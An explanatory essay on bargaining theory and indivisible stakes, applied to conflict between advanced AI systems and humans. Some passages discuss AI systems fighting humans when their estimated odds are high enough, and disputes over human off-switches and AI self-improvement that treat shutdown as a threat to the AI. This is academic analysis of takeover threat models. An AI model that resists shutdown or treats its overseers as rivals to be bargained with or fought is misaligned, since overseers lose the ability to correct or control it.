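# Indivisible Stakes and Winner-Take-All Resources in Conflict Between Advanced AI Systems

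## What makes a stake indivisible?

An indivisible stake is something in dispute for which no available division satisfies every party. The obstacle may be physical, as with a throne that seats one monarch, or it may come from how the parties value the stake. The idea is part of the bargaining theory of war, which political scientists use to explain fighting as a failure to agree. Fighting destroys lives and goods, so when rivals can divide what they want, some division usually leaves both better off than a fight would, but when they can't, there may be no such division.

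The same problem arises for advanced AI systems, and for the people or states that control them, because several of the things they might fight over seem indivisible. One is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. An actor with such a lead could set up a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that no rival could challenge. A singleton would be one way to bring about value lock-in, the fixing of one set of values or institutions for a very long time. Whether any of these is really indivisible is far from settled, and most of the tools for studying this question come from older work on states, thrones and holy places.

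### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war is costly, and could save the cost by agreeing in advance on roughly what the war would have given them. In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. The model treats war as a costly lottery, in which each side wins with some probability and the fighting wastes something whoever wins. The settlements that every party prefers to fighting make up the bargaining range.

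*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a version in which fighting destroys part of the prize. A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes all that remains. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Suppose A is somewhat stronger, with p = 0.6, and war destroys a fifth of the prize, so d = 0.2. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A will refuse any share below 0.48. B will refuse any share below 0.32, so A can have at most 0.68. Both therefore do better by settling on any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 than by fighting. This range is 0.20 wide, and its width equals d for any p, because the parties are bargaining over the part of the prize that war would destroy.

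A bargaining range does not guarantee peace. The parties may misjudge each other. If both sides in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They may also face a commitment problem, in which all sides prefer an agreement to fighting but at least one would later gain by breaking it. Indivisibility is a separate problem, in which the range may exist in theory but no available settlement falls inside it.

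Suppose the prize in the running example must go whole to one side. The other side gets 0, but A can get 0.48 by fighting and B can get 0.32, so neither would accept the certainty of getting nothing. Fearon thought that this could explain a war between rational states in principle, but rarely in practice. Powell argues that it can't even in principle, because the two sides could agree to draw lots for the prize and avoid the damage of fighting.

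The size of the pieces matters as much as whether the prize can be divided at all. If the prize in the running example came in two equal halves, each side could take one, because 0.5 lies between 0.48 and 0.68. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move up to 0.64–0.84. A would then rather fight than accept half, and B would rather fight than let A have both halves. Dividing the prize into three equal pieces would make a deal possible again, with two for A and one for B.

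The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, from an introductory course on international relations, say that war results if the disputed thing is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range. This rule is slightly too simple, because one side may prefer to yield. The slides follow Fearon in giving each side a fixed cost of fighting, separate from the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is 0.95, and B's cost of fighting is 0.08. War is then worth 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03 to B, so B gives up the whole prize without a fight, however narrow the range. A dispute over an indivisible stake can therefore end peacefully, if not fairly, when one side is very strong or war is very costly. In Powell's version, B never yields like this, because any chance at what remains of the prize is better than nothing. Which version suits a given conflict depends on whether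 a loser can come out of the war worse off than if it had yielded.

### Why the shape of a utility curve matters

So far, both sides have valued half the prize exactly half as much as the whole, but many parties do not. A utility curve shows how much a party values each possible share, and its shape determines how that party compares a guaranteed share with a gamble.

If a party's utility curve is concave, the first units are worth more than later ones, and the party prefers a sure half to a coin-flip for everything, as most people do with income. A party with a linear curve is indifferent between the two. If the curve is convex, later units are worth more, so the party prefers the coin-flip. A threshold is the extreme case of this preference for gambling, where a share is worth nothing below some level and as much as the whole above it.

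The running example shows how much it matters how a share's value varies with its size. Here p stays at 0.6 and d at 0.2, and the value of a share is its square root (concave), the share itself (linear) or its square (convex).

| Shape of both curves | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Shares for A that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 to 0.87 |
| Linear | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
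| Convex | 0.62 | 0.51 | none |

In the convex case, the two sides' minimum demands add up to more than the prize, so no division satisfies both. This makes the prize an indivisible stake, even though the prize itself has not changed and could still be cut at any point. If war were more destructive and destroyed 30 per cent of the prize, the demands would fall to about 0.54 and 0.44, leaving a narrow range of divisions that both sides would accept.

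A threshold on one side can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose B's valuation is linear again, but A regards any share under 0.7 as worthless. B still insists on 0.32, so the most A can get by agreement is 0.68, which is 0.02 below its threshold.

Fearon doubts that many leaders have convex preferences over war. A leader who did would be like a compulsive gambler, willing to risk the regime and the state repeatedly, and Fearon's one possible example is Hitler. But Fearon also points out that attitudes to risk only have meaning relative to some measure of the thing at issue. Economists can measure in money, but for a holy city, or the right to decide what happens to everybody, it is much less clear what "half" would be, and therefore what shape of curve to expect.

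### Four sources of indivisibility

A stake can be indivisible for physical reasons, because of how a party values its parts, because holding one part gives power over the rest, or because somebody has made division unacceptable. In real disputes, more than one of these reasons often applies.

The textbook example of a physically indivisible stake is a throne, which only one person can hold at a time. Fearon uses the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. He is not wholly convinced by the example, because the rivals could in theory have taken turns, perhaps with one ruling for three years and the other for one. Presumably nobody proposed this, and alternating kings would have offended so many conventions that the idea was unworkable at home. The parties could also have tried a side payment, in which one party gives another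 something of value in return for yielding the disputed stake. Purely physical indivisibility seems to be rare, since most cases that look physical depend on a custom about what counts as having the thing.

The way parties value a stake is a more promising explanation for indivisibility. A party could take part of the prize, but that part is worth little or nothing to it without the rest. The best-known analysis, by the political scientist Ron Hassner, concerns sacred places. *Sacred Space Conflicts* (Kono, 2017) reports three conditions from Hassner's 2003 article. The place has integrity, meaning that nobody can subdivide it without diminishing its value. It has a boundary, so the parties are talking about the same place. It is also nonfungible, meaning that no substitute or exchange of equal value exists. All three conditions describe the parties' perceptions, so a site can meet them even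 if it could be physically divided. In a later book, Hassner added that trouble arises only where more than one party needs to own such a good. The standard example is Jerusalem's Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif.

In bargaining terms, integrity rules out partition and nonfungibility rules out side payments. Kono's version of integrity is weaker than it looks, though, because dividing a place can "diminish" its value without wiping it out. In the running example with linear values, splitting the prize might reduce the value of each side's part by a fraction s. A still needs 0.48 and B still needs 0.32, for a total of 0.80, so a workable split exists as long as s is less than 0.2, the fraction that war destroys. In this model, a prize that loses value when split is indivisible only if splitting it destroys more value than fighting over it.

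Hassner believes that for important holy places the damage is that great. *holy places*, a web page summarising Hassner's articles, lists as exceptions only small folk sites at the margins of religious life, where coexistence "matters the least". The Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem is hard to fit into that exception, because it is shared and is one of the most central sites in Christianity. According to the anthropological study *In dubious Battle on the Plains of Heav'n*, the Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox and Catholic churches all hold rights of possession there under an Ottoman decree of 1852, and other churches have fixed times and places for worship. Pilgrims mostly ignore one another, and the serious fights are between clergy over property. One could reply that all the sharers are Christians, and Hassner cites the same church in support of the pessimistic view.

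In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Sosis accepts that sacred objects and enclosed spaces such as houses of worship are generally indivisible, but argues that sacred land is different. Believers hold an abstract idea of the land that must stay whole, but this idea may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute, so they can keep it intact while negotiators move the actual border. If Sosis is right, Hassner's conditions fit shrines better than they fit sacred land.

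Security concerns can make a stake indivisible even when both sides would be content with their shares, because whoever holds the larger or better-placed part can use it to seize the rest. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, territory that would affect the holder's strength in the next dispute. In the running example, suppose A's gains from a settlement would raise its chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.9. From then on, A would accept nothing below 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves B at most 0.28. B can expect 0.32 by fighting now. If B cares nearly as much about the future as about the present, it fights, even if A offers it the entire prize for the first round.

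Powell's general condition for such a breakdown is that the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. With d = 0.2, any rise above 0.25 is enough. Powell derives this for a shift in power that comes from outside, such as faster economic growth, and argues that the same mechanism operates when the concession itself causes the shift. Unlike a quarrel over a shrine, this is entirely a commitment problem, because B would have no reason to refuse if A could bind itself never to use its new position.

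The remaining source is construction, in which a party makes division unacceptable by the way it argues for its claim. Powell and Sosis both quote the political scientist Stacie Goddard, who holds that this happens during bargaining, through the reasons actors give for their claims. In Ulster, for example, unionists and nationalists competed for supporters over Ireland's right to govern itself, and in doing so justified their claims in terms that ruled out the other side's. Some parties may do this deliberately to strengthen their bargaining position.

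Constructed indivisibility is not permanent. Sosis notes that from 1972 successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel; Israel handed its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the remaining settlers in 2005. But undoing a constructed indivisibility can be slow and difficult. Monica Toft, who studies ethnic conflict over territory, argues that nobody has shown constructed realities to be easy to alter, and that without such evidence there is no good reason to expect a constructed indivisibility to work any differently from a natural one. Hassner argues that if parties could create and dissolve indivisible issues at will, observers could not tell in advance which disputes were dangerous, and often they can.

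## Can an indivisible stake make rational parties fight?

When parties go to war over an indivisible stake, indivisibility isn't necessarily the cause. Rivals also fight over things they could have divided, and even if a stake can't be divided, they could take turns holding it, draw lots for it, or have one side pay the other for it. Fearon and Powell agree on this much but disagree about why the parties fight anyway. Fearon still counts indivisibility as a possible cause, while Powell thinks the real cause is that the parties can't bind themselves to a settlement they would both prefer.

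### Fearon's doubts

Fearon derives the bargaining range from three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither side likes risk, and the parties can settle at any point between their favourite outcomes. An indivisible stake violates the third. Fearon adds that war over such a stake also requires low costs of fighting and some bad luck. Higher costs widen the bargaining range, so at least one of the few possible settlements is more likely to fall within it.

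He expects such cases to be rare because states usually argue about several matters at once, so the side that gives way on one can gain on another. States can also pay each other. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought and sold land, and the United States later bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If a matter has only two possible outcomes, the parties can alternate between them or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts to avoid wars between families.

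One of Fearon's examples also shows how such efforts can fail. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the United States and Spain went to war that year. Fearon accepts that leaders often can't arrange such settlements, and suggests that nationalism made trading territory harder by raising the political consequences at home. War-prone issues may therefore often be indivisible in effect. But Fearon doubts that the difficulty lies in the issue itself rather than in domestic politics or some other obstacle to a deal.

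### Powell's proof

Powell begins with a territory that must go whole to A or to B. A war over it would decide the owner but destroy some of the territory's value. In the running example, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. If they instead draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A and 40 per cent for B, each side has the same chance of winning as it would in war, but the winner receives the prize undamaged. The draw is therefore worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Their gains of 0.12 and 0.08 add up to the 0.2 that war would have destroyed.

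Both sides would accept any draw that gives A a chance of winning between 0.48 and 0.68, so the draw need not match the odds of war exactly. This is the same bargaining range as for a divisible prize, except that the parties bargain over chances instead of shares.

Powell extends the argument beyond conflicts decided by a single random draw. He considers any way of settling the dispute that can be modeled as a complete-information game, in which the players know one another's strength and aims. The game may contain any number of offers, threats and battles. The players' strategies determine the chance pA that A ends up with the prize and the chance pB that B does. Fighting destroys on average a fraction dA of the prize if A wins and dB if B wins. The game is then worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B. A random draw with the same chances but no fighting is worth pA to A and pB to B, which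 is more for both sides whenever dA and dB are above zero.

For instance, A might be able to win quickly, destroying a tenth of the prize, while B could win only through a long war that destroyed half of it. With the odds still at 0.6 and 0.4, this war is worth 0.54 to A and 0.20 to B. The draw is worth twice as much to B as the war.

Even if a better settlement always exists, Powell argues, rational parties may fight because they cannot commit to it. He compares the draw to binding arbitration in a contract dispute. Both sides will prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances are about the same in each, but arbitration has little to offer if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. Likewise, the loser of a draw holds nothing and may decide to fight after all. Powell concludes that there are two rationalist explanations for war, information problems and commitment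 problems, and he counts indivisibility as a commitment problem. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he is slightly more cautious, writing that indivisibilities are "probably best seen" this way.

### Parties that like risk

Powell says the same of parties that like risk. In the running example with convex utility curves, no division of the prize satisfied both A and B, but both would accept a random draw for it. The table compares dividing the prize with drawing for it, using the same curves.

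| Shape of both curves | Shares for A that beat war for both | Chances for A in a draw that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Linear | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Convex | none | 0.38 to 0.74 |

The parties that like risk have the widest choice of draws. Their dislike of sure shares doesn't matter in a draw for the whole prize, because nobody ends up with a part of it. A draw also gives them the gamble they want without the damage of war. They have more to gain by avoiding that damage because, on the convex curve, a prize that loses a fifth of its substance loses 36 per cent of its value.

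Fearon pointed out to Powell in private correspondence that the argument covers this case. Powell also applies it to large advantages from attacking first. There too, both sides would prefer a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as war, but each may be tempted to attack instead of honoring the lottery.

### What indivisibility still explains

Powell's conclusion depends partly on how he classifies the causes of war. Suppose A and B have no way to bind themselves, and their relative strength never changes. If they can divide the prize, A might take 0.58 and B 0.42. Each then has more than it could expect from war, so the agreement is self-enforcing. If the prize is indivisible, one of them must end up with nothing, and that party would rather fight. The parties cannot commit in either case, so the only difference is whether they can divide the prize. Indivisibility therefore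 helps cause the war, in the ordinary sense of "cause". Powell is right that the remedy is some way to hold the loser to the result, but Fearon's category remains useful for identifying disputes that need it. A 2023 course on MIT OpenCourseWare still lists indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war.

The case for taking indivisibility seriously also rests on evidence from actual wars. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that talks between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the territory it occupies and the state sees that territory as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does. Powell's proof doesn't contradict this claim about when wars happen. The state and the minority could in theory draw lots for the territory, but they would need somebody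 to make the loser accept the result.

Toft has also argued that indivisibility and long time horizons, which Toft relates to nationalism and religious belief, explain a non-trivial share of the violence since the end of the Cold War. The main case is Russia's two wars in Chechnya. These wars aren't evidence for Toft's explanation over Powell's, because one side can refuse to divide a territory in a dispute where there is also nobody to enforce a bargain.

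The bargaining model suggests one way long horizons could make a deal harder to reach. Suppose that holding a province is worth 1 a year, and that a war would cost each side 2. To leaders who look ten years ahead, the province is worth 10, so war costs each side a fifth of the stake and the bargaining range is 0.4 wide. To leaders who look a thousand years ahead, war costs each side only 0.002 of the stake, and the range is 0.004 wide. A draw could still fall inside it, but almost any disagreement about the odds would prevent a deal. Powell notes this effect in one of Fearon's later models, where the cost of war is a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of everything the province will ever yield, patience doesn't narrow the range.

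### When peace costs more than war

The model so far has assumed that keeping the peace requires no spending, but a party that holds something its rival wants may have to guard it for as long as the rival exists. Powell adds this spending to the model. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, and the two sides must together spend 0.24 a year on arms to deter each other, which leaves them 0.76. A war would destroy a fifth of the yield, but the winner would have eliminated its rival and could stop arming, so 0.80 a year would remain. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, the parties again expect 0.48 and 0.32 from war. These add up to more than 0.76, so under any peaceful division at least one side prefers to fight.

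Powell's general condition for war between very patient parties is that war destroys less than the two sides spend on deterrence plus what they lose by letting the other choose when to arm and attack. The argument also applies to divisible stakes, but it seems especially relevant to indivisible ones because the side that goes without has little to lose by attacking, and its rival may need to spend heavily to deter it.

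President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell infers from the letter that Eisenhower expected deterrence to work but worried about paying for it indefinitely. The United States did not start that war, so the letter is evidence only that a leader weighed the argument.

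Powell treats this as another commitment problem, since two parties that could promise never to attack would not need the arms. *Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005), a lecture given shortly before Powell's article appeared, lists the costs of peace as a separate mechanism, alongside indivisibility. Under either classification, a draw avoids the losses of fighting, but the winner must still maintain guards if the loser remains dangerous.

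### Do the proof's assumptions hold?

Powell's proof assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but a draw can still work if they disagree somewhat, because it avoids the destruction of war. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize, A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own at b. A will then insist on a chance of at least a(1 − d) in the draw, and B on at least b(1 − d). Some draw suits both as long as a + b is less than 1/(1 − d). When war destroys a fifth of the prize, this limit is 1.25, so two parties that each put their own chance at 0.6 can still agree on a draw, but two that each put it at 0.7 can't.

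Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. The failure to agree is then an information problem, which would prevent them from dividing the prize just as easily as from drawing lots for it. Powell doubts that this explains long wars. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. However, he describes his own emphasis on commitment as a research "bet" rather than a proven explanation.

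Misjudgment may be a bigger problem between humans and AI. Goldstein's 2024 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to such a conflict. It points out that nobody has fought a war of this kind, and that there is no obvious way to turn an AI system's test scores into a chance of victory. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so in effect put their own chance of winning at 1. In the running example they would then insist on 0.8, and AI systems that put their own chance above one in four would rather fight than accept the remaining 0.2.

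For both sides to prefer a draw to war, at least one must also care about what war destroys. Suppose again that A has a threshold at 0.7. The 0.8 of the prize that survives a war is then as good to A as the whole prize, so war is worth 0.6 to A. B values each part of the prize equally, so war is worth only 0.32 to B. Both sides would therefore prefer a draw that gives A a chance between 0.60 and 0.68. If B had the same threshold as A, war would be worth 0.4 to B, and no draw could be better than war for both. They would then have no reason to avoid war unless they cared about something besides the prize, such as the lives of their own people.

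Very unequal strength has a similar effect. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows, and bargaining models don't apply when the gap is as large as the one between people and ants. When the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a war and would almost certainly win, almost every deal in the bargaining range amounts to surrender by the weaker side.

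The last assumption is that the parties want the prize, not the fight itself or the other side's suffering. Fearon mentions that states might enjoy fighting as a "consumption good". If fighting were worth an extra 0.1 to each side in the running example, war would be worth 0.58 to A and 0.42 to B. These add up to 1, which is also the total value of a draw to the two sides.

Spite rules out a draw only when it is very strong. Suppose that each party subtracts from its own expected share a fraction w of what the other expects to get. With w = 0.5, both sides still prefer a draw to war if A's chance is between about 0.55 and 0.61, a range one-third as wide as without spite. The range closes only at w = 1, when each side values the other's loss as much as its own gain. If only A is spiteful, some range remains until A cares about nothing except B's loss.

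In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists pure spite as an exception to the rule that rational agents always have something to gain from peace. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broadly human abilities or better.) Another exception is an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents who preferred different settlements could not settle by drawing lots, because the loser would go on punishing the winner.

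Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would make other causes of conflict more dangerous by shrinking the range. Training might produce them. If developers select AI agents for scoring higher than their opponents, an agent can do well by harming an opponent even if it loses something too. Humans could also be spiteful. Goldstein cites psychological research on the pleasure people take in the suffering of out-groups, and expects many people to see AI systems as an out-group.

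### How writers on AI have used the result

Clifton's post belongs to a series from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. In the series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) discusses when research could help to prevent conflict between AGIs. Clifton makes the same argument as Powell, using an indivisible holy site as an example of a commitment problem. Two countries might like to award the site at random, but the loser has no reason to concede unless it has committed to honouring the outcome.

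An appendix to the post lists the inability to commit and "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as separate sources of conflict, whereas Powell's account treats them as one. Clifton relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues. It shows that parties that can make their commitments depend on each other's, and can randomise jointly, can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Without joint randomisation, an indivisible prize may keep them from such an outcome even if they always keep their word. Powell assumes that the parties can randomise, so Clifton's list is more complete on this point.

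In a footnote to the post, Clifton claims less convincingly that when rational agents fight because a stake is indivisible, the conflict isn't inefficient for them. Clifton defines a conflict as inefficient if all the parties would have preferred some other outcome, and a costly war over a holy site meets that definition. The loser would have done better to hand over the site at the start, and the winner to receive it without fighting. The claim seems right only for agents that don't mind the costs of fighting, such as spiteful ones.

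The same issue affects the definition of conflict in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the parties' interests partly overlap. An outcome is off the frontier if some alternative would make one party better off and none worse off. If a fair draw counts as an available alternative, two AI systems that fight when both prefer the draw are in conflict by this definition. If no such draw is available, their fight might not count as conflict under an expected-value comparison.

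Some models of humans and AI don't allow the parties to settle. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a human chooses between trusting an AGI and shutting it down first, while the AGI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If betrayal would leave the AGI worse off, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. If the AGI would gain or break even, the only equilibrium is conflict. Neither player can offer a share, a payment or a draw, so the result applies to parties that can't make a deal and isn't evidence about whether the stake is indivisible.

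In Goldstein's model, the parties can make deals that divide the resources at stake in any proportion. War happens when they disagree about their odds of winning or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein's three main causes of war are information failures, shifts in power and missing focal points. Focal points are obvious stopping places, such as rivers and borders, that help enemies limit a war. Indivisibility is not on the list, which is what one would expect if Powell is right.

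Even so, two of the disputes Goldstein describes look a lot like indivisible stakes: whether humans may keep an off-switch for AI systems, and whether AI systems may improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because letting AI systems improve a little also lets them become a little more powerful. A deal on the off-switch would also change who holds power, so both disputes are commitment problems in Powell's sense.

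The difficulty seems greater for the off-switch than for self-improvement. Self-improvement comes in degrees, and Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rational parties may still avoid war when power shifts gradually. One of Goldstein's proposals is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. An off-switch that works only some of the time is harder to imagine as a compromise, because a single shutdown attempt could end the AI system's hopes if it succeeded or human control if it failed.

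## Can drawing lots replace a fight?

Even if two rivals accept Powell's proof that drawing lots can be better for both than war, they must still agree on the odds, produce a result that neither can rig, and get the loser to hand over the stake.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, imagines two countries, A and B. Everyone knows that A would have a 90 per cent chance of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each country $1 trillion. If they could enforce an agreement, they could instead roll a ten-sided die, with nine faces for A and one for B. Each would run the same risk as in war and save $1 trillion. Without enforcement, A goes to war anyway if it loses the roll. B then survives only by winning both the roll and the war, so its chance of being conquered rises from 90 to 99 per cent. The roll is worth only a tenth as much to B as going to war straight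 away, so if B is willing to fight at all, it should refuse to roll.

### Setting the odds

In the running example, the rivals could toss a coin, because a 0.5 chance for A lies between 0.48 and 0.68. But if A's chance of winning a war were 0.8, it would reject a coin toss, because it would accept no chance below 0.64. *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device* finds the same pattern in a model where two parties compete for an indivisible prize. Parties of roughly equal strength agree to a coin flip, while very unequal ones fight. A weighted draw would solve this, but the rivals would have to agree on the weights.

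Each side has a reason to overstate its strength, because a better chance of winning a war lets it demand better odds in the draw. Honest disagreement can also prevent a deal if both sides are too optimistic about their chances. When war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the two sides' estimates of their own chances can total at most 1.25 for a deal to be possible. If A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, the total is 1.3, so no draw would be acceptable to both.

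If war destroyed a quarter of the prize, the limit would rise to 1.33, and both sides would accept a draw that gives A a chance between 0.525 and 0.55. A would still reject a coin toss, because it needs a chance of at least 0.525. The more destructive the war, the more the rivals can disagree about who would win and still settle.

### A draw that neither side can rig

In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) retells Herodotus's story of how Darius won the Persian empire. Darius and his competitors agreed that it would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain meeting place. Darius had his horse meet a mare there beforehand, so he could expect it to neigh. Elster suggests preventing such tricks by using an event that has already happened, which nobody can influence. One party should choose the event and the other should decide which outcome counts for whom, as when one child cuts a cake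 and the other picks a slice.

Official draws can go wrong too. In the American draft lottery of 1940, the serial numbers ran from 1 to 9,000, but none of the first 2,400 that officials drew fell between 300 and 600. A random draw would almost never produce such a gap. Elster blames poor mixing for a similar failure in 1970.

Rivals who can't agree on any shared device can use cryptography. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. Neither would believe a coin that the other had tossed. Blum's solution uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The simplest version has four steps:

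1. Alice and Bob agree on a one-way function f that gives a different result for every number.
2. Alice secretly picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). This commits her to x, because no other number gives the same result.
3. Bob can't work out x from f(x), so he guesses whether it is even or odd and tells Alice his guess.
4. Alice reveals x. Bob calculates f(x) himself and checks that it matches what she sent. If he guessed right he wins, and if not, Alice wins.

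For this to be fair, f(x) must not give Bob any hint about whether x is even or odd, and Blum warns that functions this secure may not exist. The full protocol avoids this problem. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes to get a number n, and Alice sends him the remainder when x² is divided by n. Bob then has to guess which of two classes x belongs to. The remainder doesn't help him, because the numbers that leave it are split evenly between the classes. Alice can't switch to a number from the other class after hearing his guess, because finding one would amount to factoring n.

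Blum assumed that nobody could factor such a number within five years, even with a thousand of the most advanced computers of 1980. Computers can now factor numbers of that size, so a modern draw would need longer numbers or a different one-way function. Other versions use quantum physics. *How to decide who keeps the car* (2011) reports on one in which Canadian and Swiss researchers used photons to outperform standard schemes.

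The same approach can produce uneven odds. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a variant in which Bob seals a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, Alice announces a 0 or a 1, and they open the envelope and combine the two numbers. The result is random if at least one of them plays honestly. If A and B used digits from 0 to 9 and kept the last digit of the sum, they would have the ten-sided die from Wei Dai's example, in which A would win on nine of the ten digits. In the running example, A would win on six.

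But cryptography can't make anybody finish the draw. Alice learns the result before Bob does, and if she has lost, she can stop answering or pretend that his guess never arrived. They could agree beforehand that silence counts as losing, but the loser could break that agreement too. Blum relies on a court. Alice and Bob sign their messages, and a judge who has seen them makes the reluctant party complete the protocol. The judge's steps are mechanical enough for a computer to follow, but somebody still has to make the loser give up the car.

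### The loser's temptation

A partition inside the bargaining range is self-enforcing while the balance of power holds, but drawing lots leaves the loser with nothing. If A loses, going to war is still worth 0.48 to it, so A will accept the result only if breaking the agreement would make it lose at least 0.48 in some other way, for example through a forfeited deposit or punishment by third parties. For B, the required penalty is only 0.32, so the stronger side is harder to deter. Even if B offered A a 68 per cent chance of winning the draw, A would have just as much reason to fight if it lost.

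If both sides expect the loser to fight, the draw makes no difference, and they might as well go to war at once. B does worse if only A can get away with breaking the agreement. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the draw, it takes the whole prize when it wins and fights when it loses, so its expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.79. B can expect at most 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.13, well below the 0.32 it could expect from war. B should refuse this draw for the same reason as in Wei Dai's example.

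A loser who already holds the stake is more tempted to fight. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) studies wars in which one side fights to keep what it has for longer, even if it expects to lose eventually. The Tamil Tigers, for instance, ran a state of their own in part of Sri Lanka for more than two decades before the government defeated them. Suppose that A holds the prize when it loses the draw, that a war would last five years, and that A values each year 5 per cent less than the one before. If A can keep the prize until the fighting ends, with its yield reduced by a fifth throughout, war is worth about 0.55 to it instead of 0.48. The rivals could avoid this by giving the stake to a neutral party before the draw, if they can find one strong enough to keep it from both.

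### Making the loss smaller

The most direct remedy is to compensate the loser. If B wins, it could pay A 0.48 in money or other goods, and if A wins, it could pay B 0.32. The loser would then have as much as it could expect from war, and the draw would decide only who gets the 0.2 that war would have destroyed. Elster describes a similar rule in Danish inheritance law, where heirs who want the same object draw lots for it. The winner is charged less than the object's market value in the final accounts. The other heirs still get most of their share from the rest of the estate, so the draw decides only who gets the discount.

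Rivals who can pay each other this much may not need a draw, because one could buy the other out. The side that is bought out must also be able to keep the payment. In Wei Dai's example, A could compensate B for giving up its one-in-ten chance and letting A take over, but A could then seize the compensation too.

Another option is to hold many small draws instead of one large one, so that luck evens out. If the prize consists of 100 equal pieces and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning each, A wins between 48 and 68 pieces about 95 per cent of the time. Those results fall inside the bargaining range, where neither side has a reason to fight. With ten pieces, A's share falls inside that range only 45 per cent of the time. But rivals could usually divide a hundred pieces without drawing lots.

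Repeated draws are more useful for something like a throne, which rivals can't divide but could hold for a year at a time. Suppose A and B draw every year to decide who holds the prize that year, and A's chance is always 0.6. The loser gets nothing this year but keeps its chances in all later years. Let δ be the value of next year relative to this year, and let holding the prize forever be worth 1. If A loses, waiting is worth 0.6δ to it and war is worth 0.48, so A waits if δ is at least 0.8. B compares 0.4δ with 0.32, which gives the same threshold. Most parties are probably patient enough for that, but the length of each term matters. If δ is 0.95, they could draw every four years without either wanting to break the agreement, but with five-year terms the loser would rather fight.

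Taking turns also gives the side without the prize something to wait for, and it involves no luck. If A holds the prize for three years and B for two, and δ is again 0.95, then at the start of A's term waiting is worth 0.37 to B, which is better than war. At the start of B's term, waiting is worth 0.57 to A.

Both arrangements fail if the holder can use its term to become too strong to remove. An actor that won a decisive strategic advantage for a single year might never have to hold a second draw. The rulers of Florence seem to have had a similar worry. They chose officials by lot for very short terms, so that nobody could use an office to get rich or strengthen a faction. But this gave officials little reason to plan ahead, and Leonardo Bruni complained that choosing them by lot removed any motive for prudent conduct.

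### When are lots fair?

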